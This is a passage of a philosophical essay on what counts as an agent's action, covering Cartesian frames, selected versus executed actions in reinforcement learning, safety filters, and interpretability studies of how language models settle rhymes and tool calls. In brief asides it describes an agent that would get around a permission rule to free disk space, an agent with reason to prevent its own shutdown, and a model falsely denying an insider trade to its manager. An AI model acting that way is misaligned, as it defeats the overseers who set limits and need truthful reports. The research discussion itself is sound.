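Prevent(*C*) = {*S* ⊆ *W* : for some *a* in *A*, *a* · *e* is outside *S* for every *e* in *E*}

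Ctrl(*C*) = Ensure(*C*) ∩ Prevent(*C*)

A fact is *ensurable* if some row makes it true in every column, *preventable* if some row makes it false in every column, and *controllable* if it is both. Suppose a woman can press a button with her left hand, with her right hand, or not at all. Pressing it lights a lamp if the power is on. *W* records whether the button goes down and whether the lamp lights.

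| | Power on | Power off |
|---|---|---|
| Press with the left hand | pressed, lit | pressed, dark |
| Press with the right hand | pressed, lit | pressed, dark |
| Do not press | not pressed, dark | not pressed, dark |

The woman can control whether the button goes down, because choosing either of the first two rows ensures that it does and choosing the last row prevents it. She can prevent the lamp from lighting but cannot ensure that it lights, so she does not control the lamp. If the power could not fail, we would delete the second column, and she would control the lamp as fully as the button. If her arms might be paralyzed, we would add a column in which nothing happens whatever she chooses, and she would control neither. Her control depends on which columns the table contains, so the definitions give no special status to movements.

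In a more drastic example from Garrabrant, someone controls whether she carries an umbrella, in rain or sun. If we add a column in which a meteor strikes before she is born, she controls nothing. Koon's dying duplicates threatened Hedden's theory in the same way. But the frame still has its rows, and she can still ensure that she carries an umbrella if no meteor strikes. We can also study what she controls on the assumption that no meteor strikes.

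The first two rows of the button table are identical. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) says that two acts with the same results in every state are the same act as far as the agent is concerned. Deleting duplicate rows and columns produces the *biextensional collapse* of the frame, which here has only two rows, "press" and "do not press". But if *W* also records which hand the woman uses, the first two rows differ, so they do not merge.

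| | Power on | Power off |
|---|---|---|
| Press with the left hand | left hand, lit | left hand, dark |
| Press with the right hand | right hand, lit | right hand, dark |
| Do not press | no hand, dark | no hand, dark |

The two tables are consistent. Let *p* be the function that maps each detailed world to its coarse description, so that "left hand, lit" and "right hand, lit" both become "pressed, lit". Wherever the detailed table has *a* · *e*, the coarse table has *p*(*a* · *e*). The number of options therefore depends on how much detail *W* includes. Goldman and Davidson disagreed about something else, the number of actions a person has performed. If the woman presses with her left hand on Monday and her right hand on Tuesday, Davidson counts two actions, although in the coarse table she took the same option twice.

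Frames also have no basic actions. If the person with the umbrella can see the weather, she has four options: always carry it, never carry it, carry it only in rain, and carry it only in sun. Either the first two or the last two can be treated as basic and the others as combinations of them, although it is natural to start with the first two. If the last two are basic, "always carry it" means following "carry it only in rain" when it rains and "carry it only in sun" when the sun shines. Garrabrant deliberately favors neither description.

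Within a given frame, though, what an agent chooses is clearly separate from what she responds to. An agent can *observe* a fact if, for any two of her options, she also has an option that matches the first when the fact holds and the second when it does not. Garrabrant proves that no fact is both observable and controllable if the environment has at least one state. If the woman could observe whether the button goes down, she would have the option of leaving it alone if it goes down and pressing it if it does not, but nothing she did could count as taking that option.

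### Moving part of a choice across the line

People who press a button rarely decide which hand to use. We can represent this by *externalizing* part of the woman's choice, which means moving it from the rows to the columns. She still chooses whether to press, but which hand she would use is now part of the environment.

| | Left, power on | Left, power off | Right, power on | Right, power off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
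| Press | left hand, lit | left hand, dark | right hand, lit | right hand, dark |
| Do not press | no hand, dark | no hand, dark | no hand, dark | no hand, dark |

The same worlds can occur as before, but she no longer controls whether she uses her left hand. She can prevent it by not pressing, but she cannot ensure it.

*Internalizing* moves something from the columns to the rows. If we make the state of the power part of the agent's choice, the table has six rows and one column, and the agent controls the lamp. It would be strange to describe the woman alone this way, but reasonable to describe her and a colleague at the fuse box working together. Garrabrant and colleagues want to describe groups in this way. A corporation, its sales department and an assistant in that department can be nested agents, each with its own table.

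The firm can also describe its disk agent both ways. If the agent is the language model and the permission rule belongs to the environment, the model cannot ensure that the archive disappears, because the rule may block its command. If the agent is the model together with whoever sets the rule, that combined agent controls whether the archive disappears. In either case, the function covers everything between the row and the resulting world without showing the steps, whereas some other models represent the execution of a command as a separate step.

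A frame likewise contains no event of choosing. It shows what an agent could do, and Garrabrant leaves what the agent actually does for a later addition. The nearest equivalent to choosing is a commitment, which deletes rows. Garrabrant and colleagues treat the agent who has committed herself as a *subagent* of her earlier self, with fewer options. Once the woman has settled on pressing, she has two rows left in the detailed table. In the coarse table she has only one row after the collapse, so she has nothing left to choose.

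### Agency relative to a frame

Garrabrant assumes there is an agent and asks what its options are. Abel and colleagues argue that whether something is an agent at all depends on a reference frame. They adopt four conditions for agency, largely from Barandiaran and colleagues: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions in pursuit of that goal. By a reference frame they mean a set of commitments that lets an observer say whether a system meets each condition, and they hold that these commitments are arbitrary.

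Their argument about the boundary resembles externalizing. One can draw the boundary of a learning program around its entire neural network and its random number generator, or around only the last few layers of the network. If the generator is outside the disk agent, the agent outputs three probabilities and the environment picks the deletion.

Whether something is the source of an action also depends on how we describe it. A bird seems to be the source of its flapping, while a wall hit by a wrecking ball does not seem to be the source of its fall. But Kenton and colleagues, who devised a method for finding agents in causal models, acknowledged that its results depend on which variables the model includes. Whether something has a goal depends on the description too. One could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has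 the goal of rolling downhill. In reinforcement learning, any behavior is consistent with a reward of zero for everything, because every action is then equally good. A policy that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if adapting means responding differently to different inputs, but not if it means changing the policy itself.

Abel and colleagues describe the argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof for later. The argument is strongest on the boundary, which people do draw in several useful places. It is weaker on goals. Because behavior fits many goals, observers cannot infer a goal from behavior alone, but Abel and colleagues note that this problem arises when nobody intervenes on the system. A doctor who cannot tell from a cough which infection a patient has runs a test rather than concluding that the infection is relative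 to a frame. On sources of action, they claim only that in some cases two plausible sets of variables give different answers, which does not show that the agency of every system is relative.

The comparison with physics is also imperfect, because physics has a rule for converting between frames and Abel and colleagues have no such rule for agency. A passenger at rest relative to a train may be moving at 100 kilometers an hour relative to the track, and nobody argues about which is her real speed because one can be converted into the other. Abel and colleagues also leave open how to choose a frame, although they suggest, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, preferring the one that best predicts or explains what a system does.

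### Whether frames dissolve the question

Some disputes about where a choice ends disappear once people say which frame they are using. If one person says that the woman had two options and another says three, they differ only because the second is recording which hand she uses. The function *p* maps one table to the other, and there is no further fact about how many options she really had. The same is true of Sutton and Barto's driver, whose actions could be movements of the pedals or torques on the tires, as long as the pedals reliably turn the wheels.

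In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the columns of the earlier table stand for what the predictor expected, and so for what is in box B. They could also stand for whether his prediction was right.

| | The predictor was right | The predictor was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She takes only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

This table has the same four outcomes as the earlier one. Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in each column of the earlier table, but here neither option is better in both columns. If the first column has a probability of 0.99 whatever she does, taking only B has an expected payoff of $990,000, compared with $11,000 for taking both. A causal decision theorist will object that this table treats the contents of box B as something the woman can still affect. A functional decision theorist will object that the earlier table holds the prediction fixed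 while her algorithm's output varies. They now disagree about which frame to use, and neither can settle this by saying that each table is correct relative to its frame, because the woman has to take either one box or two.

MacAskill's objection about computation leads to the same problem. One possible reply is that a system runs a computation only relative to an interpretation of its symbols. This causes no difficulty for someone who only wants to describe the calculators. But it helps an agent whose best option depends on the interpretation only if there is also a reason to prefer one interpretation to the other.

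People often have good reasons to choose one frame over another, so "arbitrary" is too strong a word for the choice. A detective looking for fingerprints needs a table that records the hand, while an electrician does not. An engineer deciding whether to retrain the disk agent's model or tighten its permissions needs a frame that separates the two, because a combined one would not show which to change. A customer whose files have vanished may reasonably treat the firm and its software as one agent. But people can also choose frames to suit themselves. When the harness garbles a folder name, the company that sold the model would prefer to count the harness as part of the environment, and the company that wrote the harness would prefer to count it as part of the agent. Both can draw a correct table from the same log, so they would have to argue about the table's purpose.

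## When the selected action is not the executed action

The designer of an agent that learns from experience has to decide what counts as an action, because the agent learns from a log of its actions and what followed them. When a permission rule blocks a command or a motor slips, the action the agent selected differs from the one the environment received. The designer can log either action, and the agent can learn opposite lessons depending on which one is logged.

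### Separate maps for deciding and executing

A Cartesian frame puts everything between an option and the resulting world into one function. A *Cartesian world model* divides the same ground into steps. It also assumes a line between agent and environment, but it gives the agent internal states and uses four maps to describe each moment:

- **Decide** takes the agent's internal state *i* to an action *a*.
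- **Execute** takes the environment's state *e* and the action *a* to a new state *e*′, possibly at random.
- **Observe** takes *e*′ and *a* to an observation *o*.
- **Orient** takes *o* and *i* to a new internal state *i*′.

For the disk agent, "decide" returns "delete the archive", and "execute" returns the next state of the server, which is unchanged if a rule blocks the command. The harness and the permission rule are therefore part of "execute", and the letter *a* stands for the selected action, while no letter stands for the executed action.

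An agent in such a model can value states of the environment or its own selections. A paperclip maximizer, a stock example of an agent with a single goal, has a utility equal to the number of paperclips in the environment *e*, so it gains nothing by ordering wire if the order gets lost. Another agent might have no sensors or memory, and a utility of 1 if it selects "twitch" at the first step and 0 otherwise. If this agent is paralyzed, it still gets a utility of 1 by selecting "twitch", even though nothing twitches.

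Agents of these two kinds would respond differently to a blocked command. If the disk agent values selecting "delete" whenever the disk is full, the rule that blocks the command takes away nothing it values. If it values free space instead, it has a reason to free the space in some other way, perhaps by compressing the logs or getting around the rule. Many people value both kinds of thing. A woman who wants to reduce suffering but refuses to lie, even when a lie would reduce it, cares about both the state of the world and her own acts.

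Whether an agent is safer if it values only its own actions depends on how far ahead it looks. If it values selecting "delete" tomorrow as well as today, it has a reason to prevent anyone from shutting it down tonight. It then cares about the environment as a means to making more selections.

It is hard to tell from behavior alone whether an agent's goals concern states of the environment or its own internal states and actions. A utility function over either can usually fit the same behavior, though one of the two may be much simpler.

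### Actions as interventions

Causal models break execution down further, into variables that affect one another. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) represent an agent's situation as a graph whose arrows stand for causes. In their main example, a program recommends how many calories a user should eat. Its goal is the user's fitness, and it can see the user's step count but not their actual activity level. The model specifies a probability distribution for every variable except the recommendation, because that decision comes from outside the model. If users sometimes ignore the advice, a modeler can add a variable for what they actually eat.

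*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) turns this idea into a definition of action. In its models, each variable has an equation for how its value depends on the others. An intervention, written *X* ← *x*, replaces the equation for *X* with the constant *x* and leaves the other equations unchanged. An action is a pair (*X* ← *x*, *Y*), where *X* is the set of variables the agent sets and *Y* is the set of variables she then observes.

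In the disk example, let *C* be the command and *D* the deletion. Of the two, the agent can set only *C*. Under the equation for *D*, the deletion happens if the command is "delete" and the rule allows it, which it does nine times in ten. If we set *C* to "delete", this equation still applies, and the archive disappears with probability 0.9. If we set *D* to "deleted" instead, we remove the equation, and the archive disappears whether or not anyone issued a command, as if an administrator had deleted it by hand.

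Halpern and colleagues also require that if an agent sets a variable and then observes it, she sees the value she gave it. An intervention therefore cannot fail to set its own variable, and any failure has to come later. This is Pollock's action omnipotence, limited to one variable. The assumption is harmless if the modeler picks a variable that the agent really can set without fail, but the definition does not identify that variable. If the disk agent's process can crash before it produces any text, then setting *C* can fail too, and the modeler has to move the intervention back to the selection.

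The set *Y* matters because it determines what an agent can learn about its mistakes. Halpern and colleagues retell the story of a colonial governor in India who paid a bounty for dead cobras. People began breeding cobras to collect the money, and many escaped. The governor could see that there were more cobras than before, so he learned that his policy had backfired. They contrast him with an imaginary tribe that performs a ritual every day before dawn, believing that the sun would not rise otherwise. The tribe has never missed a day, so every sunrise fits its belief. A disk agent that observed only its own commands could likewise go on believing that all of them took effect.

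### Decision processes with modified actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, ask how learning agents respond when something keeps changing their actions. They start from the Markov decision process, the mathematical form of Sutton and Barto's loop, with a reward function *R* and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. A *modified-action Markov decision process* adds one function:

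*P*ₐ(*a* | π, *s*) = the probability that the environment receives action *a* in state *s* when the agent's policy is π

If nothing interferes with the agent, *P*ₐ(*a* | π, *s*) equals π(*a* | *s*), and the process is an ordinary one. Otherwise, we need to distinguish two policies. The *virtual* policy, π, gives the probability that the agent selects each action. The *empirical* policy, *P*ₐ, gives the probability that the environment receives each action. The disk agent's virtual policy can produce quite different empirical policies, depending on how the firm restricts deletions.

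| | Delete | Compress | Ask for a disk | Nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual policy | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Empirical policy if a rule blocks one deletion in ten | 0.63 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Empirical policy if the firm rules out deletion and rescales the rest | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

The same function can represent a human supervisor who takes over, a faulty motor, or damage that an agent does to itself. Because *P*ₐ takes the entire policy as an input, it can also represent a supervisor who blocks the agent now because of how it would behave in some other situation.

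The definition contains no event of selecting, so nothing in it corresponds to the volitionist's act of will. It contains a policy and the action that the environment receives. The "selected action" is the one that would have occurred if nothing had interfered. Many real programs do draw an action before anything modifies it, and a designer can log that draw.

### Three learning objectives

Langlois and Everitt compare three objectives used in different learning algorithms. In an ordinary decision process, all three lead to the best policy, but they can lead to different policies when something modifies the agent's actions.

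*Reward maximization* is the search for the policy with the highest expected total reward, counting later rewards less. Evolution strategies do this by trying slightly different policies and moving toward those with the most reward. They use only each policy's total reward, not the individual states and actions. Since modifying the selected actions changes that total, this fully affects which policy the search finds.

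*Bellman optimality*, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, assigns a value to each action in each state:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ E[max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

The value of *a* is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action *a*′ in the next state *s*′, averaged over the possible next states. Here *a* is the action that the environment receives. *P*ₐ does not appear in the formula, which takes the maximum over next actions as if the agent were sure to perform the best one. The Q-learning algorithm estimates these values from experience. Langlois and Everitt prove that, given enough experience, it finds the policy that would be best if nothing ever modified the agent's actions, even if something modified them throughout training.

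The third objective, *policy value*, is used by the Sarsa algorithm and replaces the maximum with an average over the actions that the agent's own policy leads to. When actions can be modified, this average can be taken in two ways. *Virtual Sarsa* draws the next action from the virtual policy, so it ignores modifications, as Q-learning does. *Empirical Sarsa* uses the next action that the environment receives, so it accounts for later modifications, but it still picks its present action as if that action were certain to be executed.

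For example, an agent can make a move that earns a reward of 50, or it can first take a detour that earns a reward of 5. The detour leaves it unsteady, so the same move then fails 80 percent of the time. A failed move leaves the agent where it is, earns no reward and ends the episode. Rewards are not discounted.

Suppose the agent has taken the detour 100 times and then selected "move" each time. About 20 of those selections were executed as moves, which earned 50 each, and about 80 as staying put, which earned nothing. In a log of executed actions, "move" has an average of 50 and "stay" an average of 0. Q-learning uses the higher average and values the detour at 5 + 50 = 55, compared with 50 for going straight. A log of selected actions has 100 entries for "move", with an average of 10, so the detour is worth 5 + 10 = 15.

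| Method | Value after the detour | Detour | Going straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning from executed actions | 50 | 55 | 50 |
| Virtual Sarsa from executed actions | 50 | 55 | 50 |
| Empirical Sarsa from executed actions | 0.2 × 50 = 10 | 15 | 50 |
| Reward maximization | 0.2 × 50 = 10 | 15 | 50 |
| Q-learning from selected actions | 0.2 × 50 = 10 | 15 | 50 |

Both logs are accurate, since successful moves do earn 50 and selecting "move" does earn 10 on average. But an agent that takes the detour earns 15, so the 55 is a bad guide to what it should do. As the row for Empirical Sarsa shows, a log of executed actions is not enough to cause this mistake. The algorithm must also assume that the best next action will be available.

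### The whisky and the gold

Langlois and Everitt tested this difference in a simulated world designed by Jan Leike and colleagues. An agent crosses a grid to reach a goal, with a bottle of whisky on its path. If it moves over the bottle, it drinks the whisky and receives a small reward. From then on, the environment replaces its action with a random one 90 percent of the time. Langlois and Everitt shrank the grid to four squares by two. Random moves do less harm on a small grid, so they also biased them away from the goal, with probabilities of 0.4 each for left and down and 0.1 each for right and up. An agent that selects "right" after drinking therefore moves right only 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19 percent of the time.

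They trained agents with four algorithms and checked whether the finished policy headed toward or away from the whisky at the first opportunity. Their graphs show 15 training runs for each algorithm, though an appendix lists ten.

| Algorithm | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | No |
| Evolution strategies | No |

The appendix reports that all runs of each algorithm ended with the same behavior. The experiment is tiny, and its designers adjusted it to make drinking costly, so it mainly confirms what they had already derived. Leike and colleagues had found that Q-learning drinks and Sarsa does not, and suspected the reason was that Sarsa learns the value of the policy it follows, whereas Q-learning learns the value of the best policy. The experiment corrects this explanation, because Virtual Sarsa also learns the value of the policy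 it follows, but it drinks.

Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning would avoid the whisky if the designer logged each action before it was modified. After a drink, "right" would then count as an action that usually takes the agent somewhere else, and drunkenness would be an ordinary bad state. The algorithm, the grid and the rewards would stay the same. Sutton and Barto's convention for "north" at the edge of the grid already works this way. The designer's choice of which action to log therefore affects what the agent learns to avoid.

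The remedy works only if the modification depends on what the policy does in the agent's current state. If a supervisor blocks the disk agent because of what its policy would do on another server, we cannot treat the interference as part of how this server responds.

Recording executed actions also has a drawback, because the agent cannot learn from this record what an action is worth if that action is always blocked. If a rule blocks all deletions, the log never contains one, however often the agent selects it. The proof that Q-learning finds the right values does not cover this case, because it requires the environment to receive every action in every state again and again.

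Empirical Sarsa avoids the whisky but can still misjudge the action it is about to take. In another of Langlois and Everitt's experiments, an agent chooses among three arms of a gambling machine, which pay 1, 0 and −1. The environment reverses the agent's preferences, so the arms its policy makes least likely become the most likely. Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa put all their probability on the best arm and earned −0.46 on average. Only evolution strategies learned to adjust the policy for its actual effect on which arm was pulled. They put 65 percent on the worst arm and 2 percent on the best, and earned 0.55.

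Sometimes Empirical Sarsa's objective has no solution. Langlois and Everitt describe an agent with three actions. Action 1 is worth 2, and action 2 is worth −2. Action 3 gives a reward of 1 and lets the agent choose again, but if the policy selects it with certainty, the environment substitutes action 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that always selects action 1 would do better to perform action 3 first, which would give 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. But if it always selects action 3, action 2 follows, so action 3 is worth only 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8. Mixing actions 1 and 3 does not help, because action 3 is worth more than action 1 until the policy selects it with certainty. Lil had a similar problem, because she would want to drop her intention to press the button as soon as she had formed it.

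### Filters, delays and human overrides

Robots and control systems often need a component that modifies the agent's actions, such as a safety filter that replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Suppose a motor can safely exert between −1 and 1 units of torque. If the agent selects 3, the filter sends 1 to the motor, as it would if the agent selected 1.5. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training such an agent. The designer can count the filter as part of the environment, so that the agent's action is 3, or as part of the policy, so that its action is 1.

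They prove that the best achievable reward is the same either way. For some algorithms, the two approaches produce identical agents at every step of training. One of these, A2C, estimates the value of each state rather than each action, so it never has to assign a value to 3 or to 1. In both versions, it adjusts the probability of the action it originally selected.

The approaches differ for algorithms that estimate the value of actions. The filter changes both 1.5 and 3 to 1, so they earn the same reward, which Markgraf and colleagues call *action aliasing*. If the filter belongs to the environment, accurate estimates give every selection from 1 upward the same value, so the agent gains nothing by returning to the safe range. If the filter belongs to the policy, the algorithm calculates how much a slightly different selection would change the torque, and for selections above 1 the result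 is zero. The second problem is always present, whereas the first is milder when the estimates are imperfect, as they usually are.

Markgraf and colleagues tested an algorithm of this kind, TD3, on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a drone, steering around obstacles and managing a building's energy use. Counting the filter as part of the environment gave clearly better results on every task except the pendulum, where results were slightly worse.

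The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the selected and executed actions. With a weight of 1, selecting 3 incurs a penalty of (3 − 1)² = 4 and selecting 1.5 incurs (1.5 − 1)² = 0.25, although the motor receives the same torque in both cases. With corrections based on this distance, agents whose filter was part of the policy improved on all four tasks. On each task, the better of two such corrections did at least as well as penalizing an agent whose filter was part of the environment, but training took three to twelve times as long. The penalty gives the agent something to learn from even when the filter has removed the effect of its selection. A designer can use it without believing that the agent did anything worse by selecting 3 than by selecting 1.5.

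Delay also separates selection from execution. Large robot-control models can take tens to hundreds of milliseconds to compute their next movements, and engineers often let the robot keep moving in the meantime. The model therefore has to plan a series of movements, and the robot carries out only some of them. Suppose each computation takes five control steps and each plan covers twenty. By the time a plan arrives, the robot has spent the first five steps following the previous plan. It then carries out movements six to ten of the new plan before the next plan replaces the rest.

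*SmoothRL* (2026), from the robotics company Astribot, presents a training method for this situation. The method adjusts the model using only the movements from the current plan that the robot carried out, since the others had no consequences to learn from. However, its estimate of how good those movements were also takes into account the five that the robot was already making, because they affect where the robot ends up.

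Executed actions are a good basis for learning when the designer already knows which selections will go through. This is true of the robot, because Astribot's team fixes the timing in advance, and the schedule determines which movements will take place. In the whisky example, the agent has to learn how often its selections will fail after a drink, so it does better if the designer logs what it selected.

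The designer can also log both the selected and the executed action. In *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026), the system that chooses a robot's next action receives the last commanded motion and the motion that resulted, and it penalizes actions that would repeat a recent failure. The experiments compare it with a version that lacks this signal and with a simpler rule that switches to a different type of action after one has had no effect. With only the commands, the system could not detect that a push had failed, and with only the resulting motion, it could not distinguish a failed push from a decision to stay still.

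### Whether the best log shows what the action was

One could argue that we have a concept of action so that we can learn from and control what we do, and that an agent's action is therefore whatever it should record in order to learn well. If the whisky example were the only one, this argument would favor the volitionists, because Q-learning avoids the whisky when the designer records what the agent selected.

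No single record of the agent's actions is best for every case. Langlois and Everitt also tested the four algorithms with a supervisor's off switch, and those that correctly left the switch alone were the same ones that drank the whisky. A designer who wants Q-learning to behave well in both cases has to log selected actions in one and executed actions in the other. It would be strange if the agent's action were its selection in the whisky case but the resulting movement in the supervisor case.

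A defender could reply that what counts as an action depends on the designer's purpose, much as Abel and colleagues make agency relative to a frame. That is a reasonable way to decide what to write in the action column, but philosophers of action want to distinguish what an agent does from what happens to it, and useful logs do not make that distinction. Suppose the drunk agent selects "right", and the environment substitutes a random move to the left that would have occurred whatever the agent had selected. Davidson would compare this to a man's coffee spilling because someone jiggles his hand. Hornsby could say that the agent tried to move right and failed. Neither would count the move to the left as something the agent did, but a log of executed actions has to include it.

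Human overrides are an even clearer case. In *SmoothRL*, an operator can take control when the robot is about to fail, and the log then records the movements the operator commanded. The algorithm's estimate of an action's value does not depend on who selected the action, so the robot learns from the operator's actions in the same way as from its own.

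## Where a language model's choice lies

A designer can log a robot's selected actions because specific code produces them. It is harder to know what to log for an agent built on a language model, which selects its output one piece of text at a time and may write hundreds of pieces before it does anything. Volitionists hold that an inner act comes before the output, and Mele holds that deciding is a momentary mental action. If either account applies to such an agent, something in the model should settle what the agent will do before it writes the command. Researchers with access to a model's parameters can look for this directly, because they can record the numbers it computes and change them during a run.

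### From the request to the deletion

When the employee asks the disk agent to free space, software first splits the request into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called *activations*, and updates them through a series of layers. It uses the activations at the last token to compute a score for every token it could write next. A short program called a sampler converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token and adds it to the text. The process then repeats with the longer text.

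Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. The disk agent might write several hundred tokens about the logs and the archive before it begins a tool call, which is a command to the harness. Writing the call takes several cycles, so at some point the agent has written "delete" but not yet the name of a folder. The harness doesn't run the operation until the call is complete.

A language model's reasoning complicates the distinction between choice and output, because each token leaves the network and returns as input. If the agent is the network alone, its reasoning is a series of outputs that it reads back, like the notes of someone doing a long sum on paper. If the agent also includes the software that stores the text, the reasoning happens inside the agent, and a tool call that follows is its first output.

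### The model or the sampler

Suppose the next token will be either "delete", with a score of 2, or "compress", with a score of 1. The sampler usually gives each token a probability by this formula:

P(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, and *T* is the *temperature*, a setting the developer picks. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "delete" is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73. At a temperature of 0.5, dividing by *T* doubles both scores, and the probability rises to 54.60 / (54.60 + 7.39) = 0.88.

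| Token | Score | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "delete" | 2 | 73% | 88% |
| "compress" | 1 | 27% | 12% |

At a temperature of 0, the sampler always takes the highest-scoring token. At any other temperature it draws at random, so at a temperature of 1 it will pick "compress" in about 27 of 100 runs. In those runs, it is unclear whether the model or the sampler chose to compress the logs.

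Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, would say that the model preferred to delete, because he holds that the order of the scores shows what a model prefers, whatever the sampler draws. Suppose an agent has traded on inside information and has to report to its manager. If admitting the trade scores higher than denying it but the sampler draws a denial, the report looks like a deliberate lie although the model preferred to tell the truth. Shkolnikov calls the inference that the model preferred to lie *selection misattribution*.

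However, a model can prefer an option without having chosen it. One could argue that the model did choose "compress", because its scores gave that option a 27 percent chance and a policy in reinforcement learning is just such a set of probabilities, but scores of 2 and 1 leave both options open. The sampler would treat any other two words with those scores in the same way. If choosing means settling on one option, the model and sampler choose only together, when the sampler makes its draw. Whether this is the agent's choice then depends on whether the random number generator is part of the agent, and Abel and colleagues think people can either include it or leave it out.

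A man who can't decide between two restaurants may toss a coin, and we still say that he chose the one he went to. He decided to use the coin and could have rejected the result. The model did not decide to use a sampler, but it can sometimes reject the result. The drawn token becomes part of its input, so after the sampler draws "compress" in its reasoning, the model may then write that compressing the logs would free too little space.

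The order of the scores can also mislead, because several tokens may express the same option. If "compress" has a probability of 0.4 and "delete" and "erase" have 0.3 each, the highest-scoring token is "compress", but the agent will delete the archive in 60 percent of runs. Shkolnikov's test works best when each option has exactly one token.

He makes a stronger point about asking a model what it chose earlier. Suppose a user tells a model to pick a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Later the user asks for the number, and the model answers "7". If the temperature is 0 until that last question and higher afterwards, every run reaches the question in the same state, yet the answers can differ. So the model cannot have held one secret number in the runs that end in "7" and another in the runs that end in "4". It may have been more likely to give some numbers all along, but the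 random draw at the end determined which one it gave. By the same reasoning, if the firm asks the disk agent on Friday why it deleted the archive, its answer is new text and does not show that it had this reason when it issued the command.

### Planning a rhyme

Researchers have to examine a model's activations to find a choice that comes before the output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To test whether the model looked for a rhyme only when it reached the last word, they built a replacement model that roughly reproduces Claude's computations using more interpretable parts called *features*. Features for the words "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the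 line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

Lindsey and colleagues then changed these features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model tended to write a line ending in "habit". When they suppressed both features and added one for "green", the edit affected the final word only if they made it at the line break. They injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 percent of the time. The rest of the line changed to suit the new ending. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, for example, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

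"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for planned words in only about half of the poems studied. Either the model does not always plan, or the method missed some of the plans. The paper also estimates that the method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts tried.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the plan?* that people outside Anthropic cannot reproduce the result on Claude. They developed a simpler test and applied it to 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations at the end of many lines that rhyme with one sound, did the same for another sound, and subtracted the first average from the second. They then added a multiple of this difference to the activations at a single token, before the model began the second line. Changing activations in this way is called *steering*.

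In one example, the first line ended in "wing" and Gemma 2 9B continued with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After steering toward words that rhyme with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Except for the models that were worst at rhyming, steered models produced the new rhyme about as often as unsteered models produced the original one. In a second task, steering at a question mark changed both the noun a model gave as its answer and whether it wrote "a" or "an" before it.

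Maar and colleagues also checked whether the words in the middle of a line prepare for the rhyme. They removed the first line and the final word of the second, then asked each model to complete the rest. Every model supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance.

These experiments show that something inside a model can cause it to write a particular word several tokens later. But in the carrot poem, "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break. A person with two rhymes in mind has narrowed her options but not yet picked one, and Mele would not count that as a decision.

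### Changing a tool call

For an agent, it matters more whether researchers can find its choice of a tool. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took two or three example requests for each tool, such as questions about the weather, and averaged the activations at the last token of the prompt to get one list of numbers per tool. They could then predict which tool a new request called for by finding the list closest to its activations.

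Being able to predict the right tool from a model's activations is weak evidence of a choice on its own, because the activations might record only what the request is about. A program that saw only the words of the request could predict the tool about as well. Similarly, someone who knows that a diner is a vegetarian can predict, before the diner has seen the menu, that he won't order the steak.

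Wu and colleagues therefore subtracted one tool's list from another's and used the difference to steer the model. They tested eight models with 4 billion to 27 billion parameters on 15 invented tools, which form 210 ordered pairs. Depending on the model, steering made it call the target tool in 56 to 78 percent of pairs, compared with 0 to 1 percent without steering. Random changes of the same size worked in at most three of the 210 pairs.

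When steering switched which tool a model called, some models adapted the rest of the call to the new tool. When steering turned a request to translate "hello" into a call to a music player, Gemma 3 4B gave "hello" as the song's name. The same thing happened when Wu and colleagues supplied the new tool's name instead of steering the model, so the steered model may have been responding to the name it had just written.

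These success rates come from changing the model's last layer, where an edit affects only the scores for the next token. The edit could therefore change only the first word of the call, and four of the tools, including the weather and news tools, had names beginning with "get". When Wu and colleagues tried to steer a weather request toward the news tool, the models wrote "get", as they would have done anyway, and then finished the name of the weather tool.

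They therefore repeated the test at earlier layers of three models and compared their original edit with one designed only to raise the score of the target's name. In the middle layers, the original edit switched more calls, so part of the selection takes place before the model computes its final scores. However, the prompt already contained the opening of a tool call, so the tool's name was the next thing the model had to write. Unlike in the poetry experiments, they located a choice here within a single cycle, just before the output.

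As Wu and colleagues strengthened the edit, the activations changed smoothly, but the call switched from one tool to the other in a single step. That step need not be a moment of decision, because any rule that always takes the highest-scoring token will turn a gradual change in the scores into a sudden change in the output.

### Whether the reasoning produces the decision

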